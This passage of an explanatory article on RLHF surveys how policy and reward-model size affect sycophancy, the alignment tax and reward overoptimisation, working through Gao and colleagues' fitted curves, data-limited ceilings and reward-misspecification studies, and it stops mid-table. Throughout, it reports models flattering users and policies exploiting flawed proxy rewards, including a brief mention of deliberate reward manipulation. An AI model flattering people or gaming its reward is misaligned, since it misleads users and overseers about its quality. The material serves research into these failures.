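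Parallel lines also mean that small policies gain as much reward as large ones at the same KL, which fits the similar Elo gains in the crowdworkers' comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had found larger gains for larger policies on TruthfulQA, but that benchmark measures one ability, while the crowdworkers judged whole conversations. The prediction covers only the proxy reward, and it doesn't establish how far a large policy can move from its starting point before people stop liking the results.

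The researchers also conjectured that much of RLHF may consist of making the model's existing good responses more frequent, because the reward from best-of-n sampling follows a similar curve. On this view, new skills would show up as a departure from the line.

### Why small policies were hard to train

The lines were less regular for small policies. Smaller models were generally harder to stabilise, and some runs became so unstable that the researchers stopped them early. Even a 3B model that they had first trained on Python code was too unstable to include in their results. Small policies also collapsed in Huang and colleagues' later experiments with open models.

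Bai and colleagues suspected that the cause was their data from the 52B model, which had trained the reward models to distinguish good 52B responses from better ones. A 13M model is 4,000 times smaller and makes mistakes that rarely appear in such data. The reward model has had little training in ranking these mistakes, so PPO will reinforce whichever ones happen to score well.

This makes it hard to attribute the instability to size alone. A small policy might train more smoothly against a reward model trained on small models' responses, but Bai and colleagues didn't test this. Matching the reward model's size to the policy's didn't solve the problem, because the small reward models had learned from the same 52B responses. The training settings may also have contributed. PPO can reuse each batch of responses for several rounds of updates, and Bai and colleagues found that more rounds usually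 made training more stable. They used one round in the main comparison of sizes and four for their final 52B policy.

The small policies improved a surprising amount. The researchers noted that policies more than fifty times smaller than the models used to collect the data still learned to write responses that crowdworkers preferred.

### Small models lost ability and large ones did not

Bai and colleagues tested how RLHF affected general ability on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, science questions and passage completion. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the small models' average score and raised that of the 13B and 52B models. The one exception to the large models' improvement was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. With worked examples, the two large models scored about the same as before RLHF.

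The researchers called the loss an "alignment tax" and placed the boundary at about 10B parameters. They saw the same pattern in programming when they gave models trained on Python code the usual RLHF for conversation, which included almost no code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the small models got worse and the larger ones improved. The large models also improved on TruthfulQA, and the gain grew with size.

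The most likely explanation is that large models lose less of what they already know when they learn new behaviour. Bai and colleagues cited earlier evidence that larger models forget less when they train on a new task, but acknowledged that the 52B data might also have contributed. The question format may also have exaggerated the contrast, because listing the possible answers in the prompt helped large models and hurt small ones. This made some scores jump suddenly with size.

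The large models' gains were modest. A prompt with a few examples of helpful behaviour improved the 52B programming model's HumanEval scores by more than RLHF did. It is safer to conclude that RLHF did the large models little harm. Even this doesn't hold in every setup, since Ouyang and colleagues' 175B policy lost 18 points on SQuADv2 when trained with plain PPO. The 10B boundary was observed with Anthropic's models, data and benchmarks in 2022.

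### Agreement with the user across sizes

Preference and benchmark scores can both rise while a model gets worse in a way that neither measures. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues tested for one such fault, sycophancy, which is the tendency to choose the answer the user would like. They put questions about politics, philosophy and language research to Anthropic models that varied in size and amount of RLHF. Each prompt described a user whose views pointed to one of the answers.

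Larger models agreed with the user more often, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. The large models already agreed with the user after pretraining, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Perez and colleagues also found that the preference model rewarded agreement, so PPO's reward did not discourage it.

One possible reason PPO didn't increase agreement is that a model that nearly always agrees has little room to agree more. In the formula of Shapira and colleagues, the change from training is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model agrees. This product is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time but only about 0.05 for one that agrees 95% of the time.

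The finding about pretrained models didn't hold for every developer's models. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models and reported the results in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*. With a prompt close to Anthropic's, two of the pretrained models agreed with the user 57% and 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Two later models with instruction training were clearly sycophantic. The difference from Anthropic's results is unexplained, but size alone can't be the cause of the sycophancy.

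*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed the same behaviour through the stages of training in three open models, using the questions from Perez and colleagues. The preference stage used DPO or a variant of it, not PPO.

| How often the model agreed with the user | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
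| OLMo 3, 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

Most of the agreement was in place before preference training began, which supports the original result that RLHF isn't its main source. However, Shapira and colleagues found that a PPO policy gave in to users' false beliefs more often than its SFT model did. In models of 7B and 8B, Yao and colleagues found that every pretrained model gave weight to a claim in the prompt, but a separate behaviour, giving up a correct answer after the user objected, came mostly from later training.

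Recent results on size also differ from those of 2022. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models held their position better when users kept pressing them. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), resistance rose with size across five Qwen models from 2B to 14B, although it differed by a factor of two between two 4B models from different generations. *SyPS* (2026) found that a 70B model was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, and that sensitivity varied widely among models of 7B to 14B. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) found that sycophancy mostly increased with size in models that also process images.

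These studies compare finished models, which differ in training as well as size. Perez and colleagues varied size and the amount of RLHF separately, which none of the newer comparisons does. The results suggest that larger models don't necessarily flatter users more, and that training can matter more than size.

The same is true of reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions that reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. A 0.6B model sided with the user 43% of the time, compared with 24% for an 8B model from the same family. But an 8B model from another developer sided with the user 58% of the time.

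### An error that the judge shares

Flattery is hard to detect with the usual measures because the people who supply the preferences often like it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data of Bai and colleagues. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response the crowdworkers chose, though truthful responses also had an advantage. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds that the preference for validating responses varies between datasets and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

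Suppose a flattering response is worth 1 point less to the user than an honest one, but people's liking for flattery adds 1.5 points to its score. A reward model that accurately predicts people's preferences will score the flattering response 0.5 points higher, and so will a gold reward model trained on the same people's preferences. The gap between the proxy and gold scores is zero, and both scores rise as the policy learns to flatter. Human judges with the same taste will prefer the flattering response 62% of the time, so the policy's win rate also rises.

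A larger reward model doesn't solve this, because it predicts the judges' choices more accurately, including the mistaken ones. Splitting the data doesn't help either, because both halves reflect the same preferences. Replacing the human judge with an AI may not be enough. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, an open Google model, which was following written principles that discourage sycophancy, and the reward model still rewarded sycophancy.

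Detecting the error requires a standard independent of the judge's taste. Perez and colleagues checked whether the answer followed the user's views. Sharma and colleagues used false beliefs with known correct answers. They had a model write 4,096 flattering responses to each belief, a few of which corrected the user anyway, and used Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 to select the best. For the hardest cases, the selected response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth, selecting from the same responses, would have lowered this to about 25%.

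The problem appeared in a released product in April 2025, when users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered them excessively. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed it. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users had responded well to it in live comparisons, and OpenAI released it. The company restored an earlier version within days and later blamed too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

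## Reward models of different sizes scored by a gold reward model

A gold reward model may share people's bias towards flattery, but it lets researchers measure precisely how far a policy can be optimized against an imperfect copy of the gold model before the gold model's scores fall, and how much further it can be optimized when the copy is larger. Gao and colleagues made these measurements in 2022, using the 6B reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model.

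The researchers trained proxies of 3M to 3B parameters on 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs that the gold model had labelled, and kept the rest for testing. They left out two even smaller proxies that scored close to chance. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, with PPO in one set of runs and best-of-n in the other, and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model. Zero is the policy's average score before optimisation, and one unit of gold reward is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores. Later sections cover their runs with a 6B policy and with a KL penalty.

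In one published example, a 12M proxy reward model chose the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers sampled | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
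| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward can only rise as the number of samples grows, while the gold reward goes up and down. The curves become smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

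PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) The best-of-n curve is a parabola, and the PPO curve bends more gently because log d grows much more slowly than d.

The researchers chose both formulas by trial and error. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting curve extrapolated worse. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). They had no such advance prediction for PPO, and they used mostly default PPO settings, so other settings might give different trends. Neither formula described the proxy reward well.

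With both methods, β falls as the reward model grows. For PPO, α barely depends on the reward model's size, so the fit uses one α for all the proxy reward models and only β varies with size. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so going from 30M to 300M parameters changes them about as much as going from 300M to 3B.

With PPO, α is the same for reward models of every size. At a KL of 1 nat, log d is zero, so the gold reward equals α regardless of β. According to the formula, a larger reward model therefore has no advantage at that point, but its advantage grows as training continues. Someone who stops PPO early could easily conclude that the reward model's size doesn't matter.

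### Where the gold reward peaks

The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/2β, with a gold reward of α²/4β

For PPO the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1. At that point the bracket in the formula, α − β log d, equals β, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of βd

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold reward for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

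The next table applies the PPO formula to invented coefficients, with α = 1 for both reward models.

| | Smaller reward model, β = 0.4 | Larger reward model, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 20 nats | 106 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Gold reward at 20 nats | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Gold reward at 106 nats | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 148 nats | 786 nats |

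Lowering β by a quarter raises the peak gold reward by about 70%, but the policy reaches that peak at more than five times the KL divergence, because the peak's location depends exponentially on 1/β. A developer who switched to the larger reward model but kept the old stopping point would get only about half of the improvement. Training against the smaller reward model up to the larger one's stopping point would be worse, since the policy would lose most of the gold reward it had gained.

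The PPO curve is broad near its peak. Whatever the coefficients, the formula implies that stopping at half the ideal KL gives a reward about 5% below the peak, and stopping at twice the ideal KL gives one about 8% below. A rough estimate of the peak's position is therefore good enough in practice, as long as it isn't off by a factor of five.

For best-of-n, reaching the peak usually takes more samples than is practical. With α = 1 again and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, at a KL of 6.25 nats, which requires about 1,400 samples per prompt. With β = 0.15, the peak rises to 1.67, but reaching it takes 11.1 nats and about 180,000 samples. A better reward model would thus require so many samples to reach the peak that overoptimisation would stop being a practical concern for best-of-n.

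### Best-of-n against PPO

PPO uses more KL than best-of-n for both improvement and overoptimisation because of how it searches. Best-of-n can only return a response that the starting policy generated, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n. PPO updates the policy repeatedly, and each update builds on the last. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

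PPO and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. Early on, PPO needs a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaks higher. Human judges also favoured PPO in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which trained 7B policies on both human and simulated preferences. Crowdworkers preferred the PPO policy to a fixed OpenAI model 55% of the time, compared with 51% for best-of-n and 44% for the SFT model.

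The KL values for best-of-n need a small correction because Gao and colleagues computed them with a standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, that gives only an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this. For example, if a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and one is better, the best-of-n policy can't be more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting policy, however many samples are drawn. The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

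The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice, as is normally the case with long answers. It is less reliable when responses are likely to repeat, as in 60,000 attempts at a riddle whose answer is "A sponge". The true best-of-n curve may therefore be somewhat more compressed at high KL than the published one, in which case best-of-n uses even less KL than the published curve shows.

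### Selection on noise and failure on unfamiliar text

Gao and colleagues also interpreted α and β using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They drew on a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant of the ways this happens.

Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, that both are normally distributed, and that both average zero. A response with a high proxy reward then owes its score partly to quality and partly to luck:

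expected gold reward = proxy reward × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the gold reward and N is the variance of the noise. With V = 1 and N = 0.25, a response with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1.6. This shortfall is called regressional Goodhart in the classification. It makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, so the researchers linked it to α. Since the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, the difference between its slope and α indicates how much of the optimisation goes into selecting responses whose noise happens to raise their proxy reward.

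Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall. To explain a fall, the researchers pointed to extremal Goodhart, where the policy's responses are unlike those in the reward model's training data, and they linked this effect to β. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison the proxy learned from, the proxy will keep rewarding length when the policy writes answers longer than any in the data, even ones that are far too long. On this reading, β falls with size because larger reward models stay accurate further from their training data.

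A reader of the researchers' online summary doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Leo Gao replied that simple independent noise can be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

Later theory blurs it further, because the shape of the noise matters as well as its variance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied errors with heavy tails, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. When such errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, an extremely high proxy reward almost always comes from a huge error. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards then brings the expected gold reward back to the starting policy's average. Noise alone can therefore make a gold curve rise and fall, with no change in how reliable the reward model is. But independent noise can't push the gold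 reward below its starting level, so a policy that ends up worse than it began needs another explanation.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4B and 7B parameters, and mostly found score distributions close to normal. They also searched for token strings that the 7B model scores highly. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from its starting point and raise its average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. So heavy-tailed noise is an unlikely cause of overoptimisation in these models, and the original reading of β remains plausible. But Gao and colleagues only inferred that reading from the shape of the curves and didn't directly measure the reward models' errors on unfamiliar text.

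Another category is adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for more capable models.

### How many comparisons the proxies needed

Performance depends on the amount of preference data as well as the reward model's size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that threshold they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach the threshold, though Gao and colleagues noted that other experiments at OpenAI contradicted this.

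The small proxies were limited by the amount of data, and repeating the same data barely helped. A reward model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which took the same number of training steps as the four passes, brought it to 0.655.

More data also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. The researchers suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one reached that loss through size and the other through data. They found some weak evidence for this. If this is true, a developer can use a larger reward model or more data, whichever is cheaper.

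New comparisons can also come from the policy as it changes. In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and run PPO again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that α and β stay the same, and that the distances add up. The rounds together then yield

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

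The last term is the benefit of iterating. With the earlier invented values of β = 0.4 and 20 nats in total, a second round adds 1.2 to the gold reward and a fourth adds 0.5.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) ran four rounds of PPO on a 410M policy. They used a 7B gold reward model, proxy reward models of 70M and 160M, and comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round. The improvements shrank after the third round, which is consistent with the logarithm in the prediction. The 160M proxies consistently gave better results than the 70M ones.

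But the formula doesn't describe the procedure that worked best, which was to return to the SFT model at the start of every round and train the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly, because a policy that had overoptimised once rarely recovered. Restarting from the SFT model made the policy cover the whole distance again each round, so the gain must have come from a better reward model and not from dividing the distance into shorter stretches. A little overoptimisation still remained after four rounds.

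### What a synthetic judge leaves out

In the riddle above, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, and the experiment counts that as an improvement because the gold model is right by definition. In the online discussion, leogao distinguished three gaps in RLHF: the reward model doesn't fit its data perfectly, it becomes less reliable on unfamiliar responses, and the data don't fully reflect what people want. The gold-model experiments cover only the first two. He wrote that the third plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

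The gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 models, so they may also make some of the same mistakes. If they do, the gold reward would fall later than human judges' approval.

*AlpacaFarm* tests how much the perfect consistency of gold labels matters. The researchers trained policies on preferences from people, from a varied group of simulated annotators with added noise, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. Inconsistency, measured as how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others, was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy simulation and 0.10 for GPT-4. With human and noisy simulated labels, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With GPT-4 labels they never fell, although GPT-4 agreed with the human majority more often than the noisy annotators did.

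Inconsistent labels can't be the only cause of overoptimisation, since Gao and colleagues observed it with perfectly consistent ones. But the result suggests that a reward model trained on human labels will reach its peak sooner than one of the same size trained on gold-model labels. The peaks in Gao and colleagues' curves are therefore a poor guide to when a real training run should stop. Their finding that larger reward models delay the peak is more reliable, because it comes from comparing reward models trained on the same labels.

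### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a formula for the best gain that a given number of comparisons can support, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They tested it with best-of-n and policy tilting, not PPO. Tilting scales the probability of each response in proportion to the exponential of its proxy reward, which is the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They calculated it by reweighting responses they had already sampled, without training a policy.

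Their theory starts from a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is suitable with probability p. The data are M comparisons between responses in the pool, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The policy sees the comparison results and the prompt, then picks a suitable response. Its gain is the expected gold reward of its choice minus μ.

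The KL budget K sets one limit on the gain. For any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

t · gain ≤ K + log E₀[ e^(t(R − μ)) ]

where E₀ is the average over the starting policy's choices. That policy knows nothing about the rewards, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved a limit of this form for any reward whose tails under the starting policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and noted that a better training algorithm cannot raise it.

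The data set another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about the remaining responses, so each of those still has an expected reward of μ. At best, the policy picks the best of the suitable responses that appear in the data, or settles for a gain of zero if they are all below average. Call the gain from this perfect choice Z. The exponential of a maximum is never more than the sum of the exponentials, so

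E[ e^(tZ) ] ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. Dividing by t again gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t minimises it. Both limits apply at once, so

gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a suitable choice of comparisons gets within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when K and M are large. Noise in the labels doesn't change the ceiling, though approaching it may take more data.

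The smaller of the KL budget and log(1 + 2pM) determines the result. A budget well below log(1 + 2pM) leaves some of the data's value unused, and a budget well above it only increases the risk of overoptimisation. With p = 1, the two are equal at about 7 nats for 600 comparisons and 13 nats for 300,000. These figures apply to best-of-n or an ideal tilted policy, and PPO would need more KL for the same gain.

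The returns to data are very slow. If p is ignored and the gain grows as √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies it by

√( log 300,000 / log 600 ) = √( 12.6 / 6.4 ) ≈ 1.4

That is 500 times as many comparisons for 40% more gain. This result depends on p, and in the full formula with p = 0.01, the same increase in data raises the ceiling by 84%, because so few of the first 600 comparisons are useful for a given prompt.

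This formula doesn't include the reward model's size, because the ceiling applies however one uses the comparisons. Within the theory, a larger reward model can bring the policy closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. But the theory assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the data, whereas reward models are meant to score responses that nobody has compared. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough stand-in for how well the data carry over to new prompts. If larger reward models generalise better, they might raise the ceiling through their effect on p, though the theory doesn't specify by how much.

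### The test with a 70B judge

The gold model was a 70B Llama reward model from Nvidia, more than ten times the size of the one Gao and colleagues used. The proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. The researchers used a 4B model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained each proxy for one pass through the data and tested it at ten points during training. At each point, they varied the amount of optimisation on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

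They then fitted the curve a + b√log M to these ten peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the curve accounts for. In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's exact preference.

| Proxy and labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B, exact labels | 0.989 | 0.989 |
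| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B, exact labels | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The curve fits well at every size, though slightly less well for the largest proxy. These figures describe the curve's shape, not its height, so they don't show how much more gold reward a 4B proxy earns than a 0.6B one.

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M or M, which had R² values of only 0.803 and 0.571 for the 0.6B proxy with exact labels and best-of-n. The evidence against log M is much weaker. Its R² was 0.990, compared with 0.992 for √log M, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted the 0.6B proxy slightly better than √log M. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, however, the tests favoured √log M.

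Over this range, the curves for √log M and log M have almost the same shape. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. They separate only with far more data, so the choice between them hardly matters when planning for realistic amounts of data. A further thousandfold increase, to 300 million comparisons, would add 85% of the rise seen so far according to √log M, and 111% according to log M.

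A bigger uncertainty is what M measures, because Aouad and colleagues added data one prompt at a time, with 300 comparisons for each. A proxy with 600 comparisons was therefore trained on two prompts in one update, while one with 300,000 was trained on 1,000 prompts in 500 updates. Part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts or from longer training. Gao and colleagues separated the effect of training steps from that of data by repeating the same comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues ran no such control.

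### When more comparisons stop helping

Counting comparisons also gives them all equal weight, but comparisons in real preference data are not equally useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on nearly every popular open preference dataset, separately and all together, and none did better than a model trained on the paper's own curated selection.

A reward model's size can also affect how much it gains from extra data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using readers' votes as labels. They used the reward models with best-of-n and GRPO, not PPO.

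Models of every size improved steadily with more data on tests of spotting well-written answers that were wrong or irrelevant. Six tests had checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and programming. The 1.5B model improved on none of these, the 7B model improved a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72B model improved on all six. A small reward model may therefore be unable to learn from data that a large one can still learn from.

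On tests of people's general preferences, more data didn't help at any model size. Style seems to be part of the reason. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. More data raised accuracy when the preferred answer was shorter and left it about the same when it was longer, so the models relied less on length. Many of the judges in these tests liked long answers, so a reward model that had stopped favouring them scored lower. When the researchers corrected for style, the 72B model mostly did better than the 7B one, but more data still didn't help.

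The forum votes were most useful where human comparisons were scarce. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on human or AI preference data, with and without prior training on the votes, and tested how well they spotted answers that looked good but were faulty.

| Reward model | Preference data for fine-tuning | Accuracy without forum votes | Accuracy with forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7,000 comparisons | 78.9% | 86.6% |
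| 7B | 800,000 comparisons | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| 72B | 7,000 comparisons | 83.1% | 89.8% |
| 72B | 800,000 comparisons | 87.9% | 87.5% |

Without the votes, the 72B model with 7,000 comparisons did about as well as the 7B model with 800,000. On this test, making the model ten times larger helped about as much as using a hundred times more data.

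## Does a larger policy exploit the reward model more?

A larger reward model is harder to exploit, but a larger policy might be better at exploiting it. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 with policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters and found almost no difference in overoptimisation. Another 2022 study found that larger agents in games and simulators often exploited flawed rewards more. Most newer experiments with language models don't show larger policies exploiting the reward model more, though at least one suggests that larger policies overoptimise sooner.

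### A 6B policy against a 12M reward model

Gao and colleagues optimised both policies against the same 12M reward model, with PPO and with best-of-n, and scored the responses with the gold model. They repeated the comparison with a 3B reward model and saw similar results.

The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward but gained less between its start and its peak. The difference in gains was clearest with best-of-n. A policy that already writes good answers presumably has less to gain from the same reward model.

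Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, so the proxy reward overstated the two policies' improvement by about the same amount.

An equal gap between proxy and gold reward can still matter more for the larger policy. Suppose at some KL the small policy has gained 2.0 in proxy reward and 1.2 in gold reward, and the large policy has gained 1.7 and 0.9. The gap is 0.8 for both, but that is 40% of the small policy's apparent improvement and 47% of the large one's. If the gaps are equal and the larger policy gains less gold reward, it must also gain less proxy reward, which doesn't quite match the roughly parallel reward lines that Bai and colleagues found for policies of different sizes.

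The 6B policy also changed more slowly, with a lower KL than the 1.2B policy after the same number of PPO steps. A developer who stopped both runs at the same step would be comparing the policies at different KLs, and could mistake the larger policy's slower change for resistance to overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues found that the larger policy neither reached its peak gold reward at a lower KL nor learned more from each training step. They had expected it to overoptimise substantially faster, since a more capable model might be better at finding responses that the reward model overrates. That would have moved the peak to a lower KL, as using a smaller reward model does.

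Wolf and colleagues later cited this finding to justify using a 410M policy, about a third the size of the smaller policy in the original test. Gao and colleagues, however, described their look at policy size as brief and warned that a trend could easily be missed with two sizes.

### Reweighting the starting model

Gao and colleagues offered a tentative explanation, which draws on a result by Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. For a single prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty maximises

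J = E[ r(y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

where both averages are over the policy's responses. Now define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only if π and π* are the same, so π* is the best policy. Aouad and colleagues used the same tilting of the starting model in place of PPO. Korbak and colleagues interpret this tilting as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

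Gao and colleagues suggested that a larger policy may simply be a better prior, because it models the human demonstrations more accurately. RLHF would then update small and large policies in the same way, and the larger one would be no better at exploiting the reward model.

The table applies the formula to three invented responses with β = 1. The exploit is a bad response that the reward model overrates.

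| Response | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Weaker model, before → after | Stronger model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1 | 40% → 60% | 80% → 87% |
| Poor answer | 0 | 0 | 58% → 32% | 18% → 7% |
| Exploit | 2 | −1 | 2% → 8% | 2% → 6% |

For the weaker model, the formula multiplies 0.40 by e, 0.58 by 1 and 0.02 by e², which gives 1.09, 0.58 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 1.82, gives the new probabilities. For both models, the ratio of the exploit's probability to the good answer's grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

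The weaker model's average gold reward rises from 0.38 to 0.52, and the stronger model's from 0.78 to 0.81. The stronger model also moves less, by 0.07 nats compared with 0.17 for the weaker model. So the formula can explain why a better starting model gains less.

This example doesn't explain why the two gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL. Lowering β in the example pushes both models further towards the exploit, and the weaker model's gold reward peaks at 0.22 nats, while the stronger model's peaks at only 0.04. If the exploit were ten times rarer in the stronger model, with a starting probability of 0.2%, its peak would move to 0.14 nats. Where the gold reward peaks depends on how often each starting model writes responses that the reward model overrates, which Gao and colleagues didn't report.

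The formula also describes an ideal policy that PPO may not reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach it. A larger policy might come closer to π*, and so also take on more of the extra probability that π* gives to exploits. The formula does not limit this effect.

Another problem is that Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in their policy-size runs. Without one, the optimal policy always gives the response with the highest reward, whatever the starting model, so both models in the example would end up giving the exploit every time. They argued that the result still applies because, in their setup, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the mathematical result extends to early stopping, but treats such results as only a rough guide to real training anyway.

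### Agents trained on flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied agents that controlled traffic, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a simulated patient, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, which gave parts of the true reward the wrong weight, replaced them with something else, or measured them in too few places. They used PPO for the traffic and pandemic tasks and other reinforcement learning algorithms for the rest. They increased the size of the value network along with the policy, and the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

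With five of the nine rewards, larger agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

| Task | True goal | Proxy reward | What larger agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merging onto a highway | Short commutes | High average speed | Stopped cars on the ramp |
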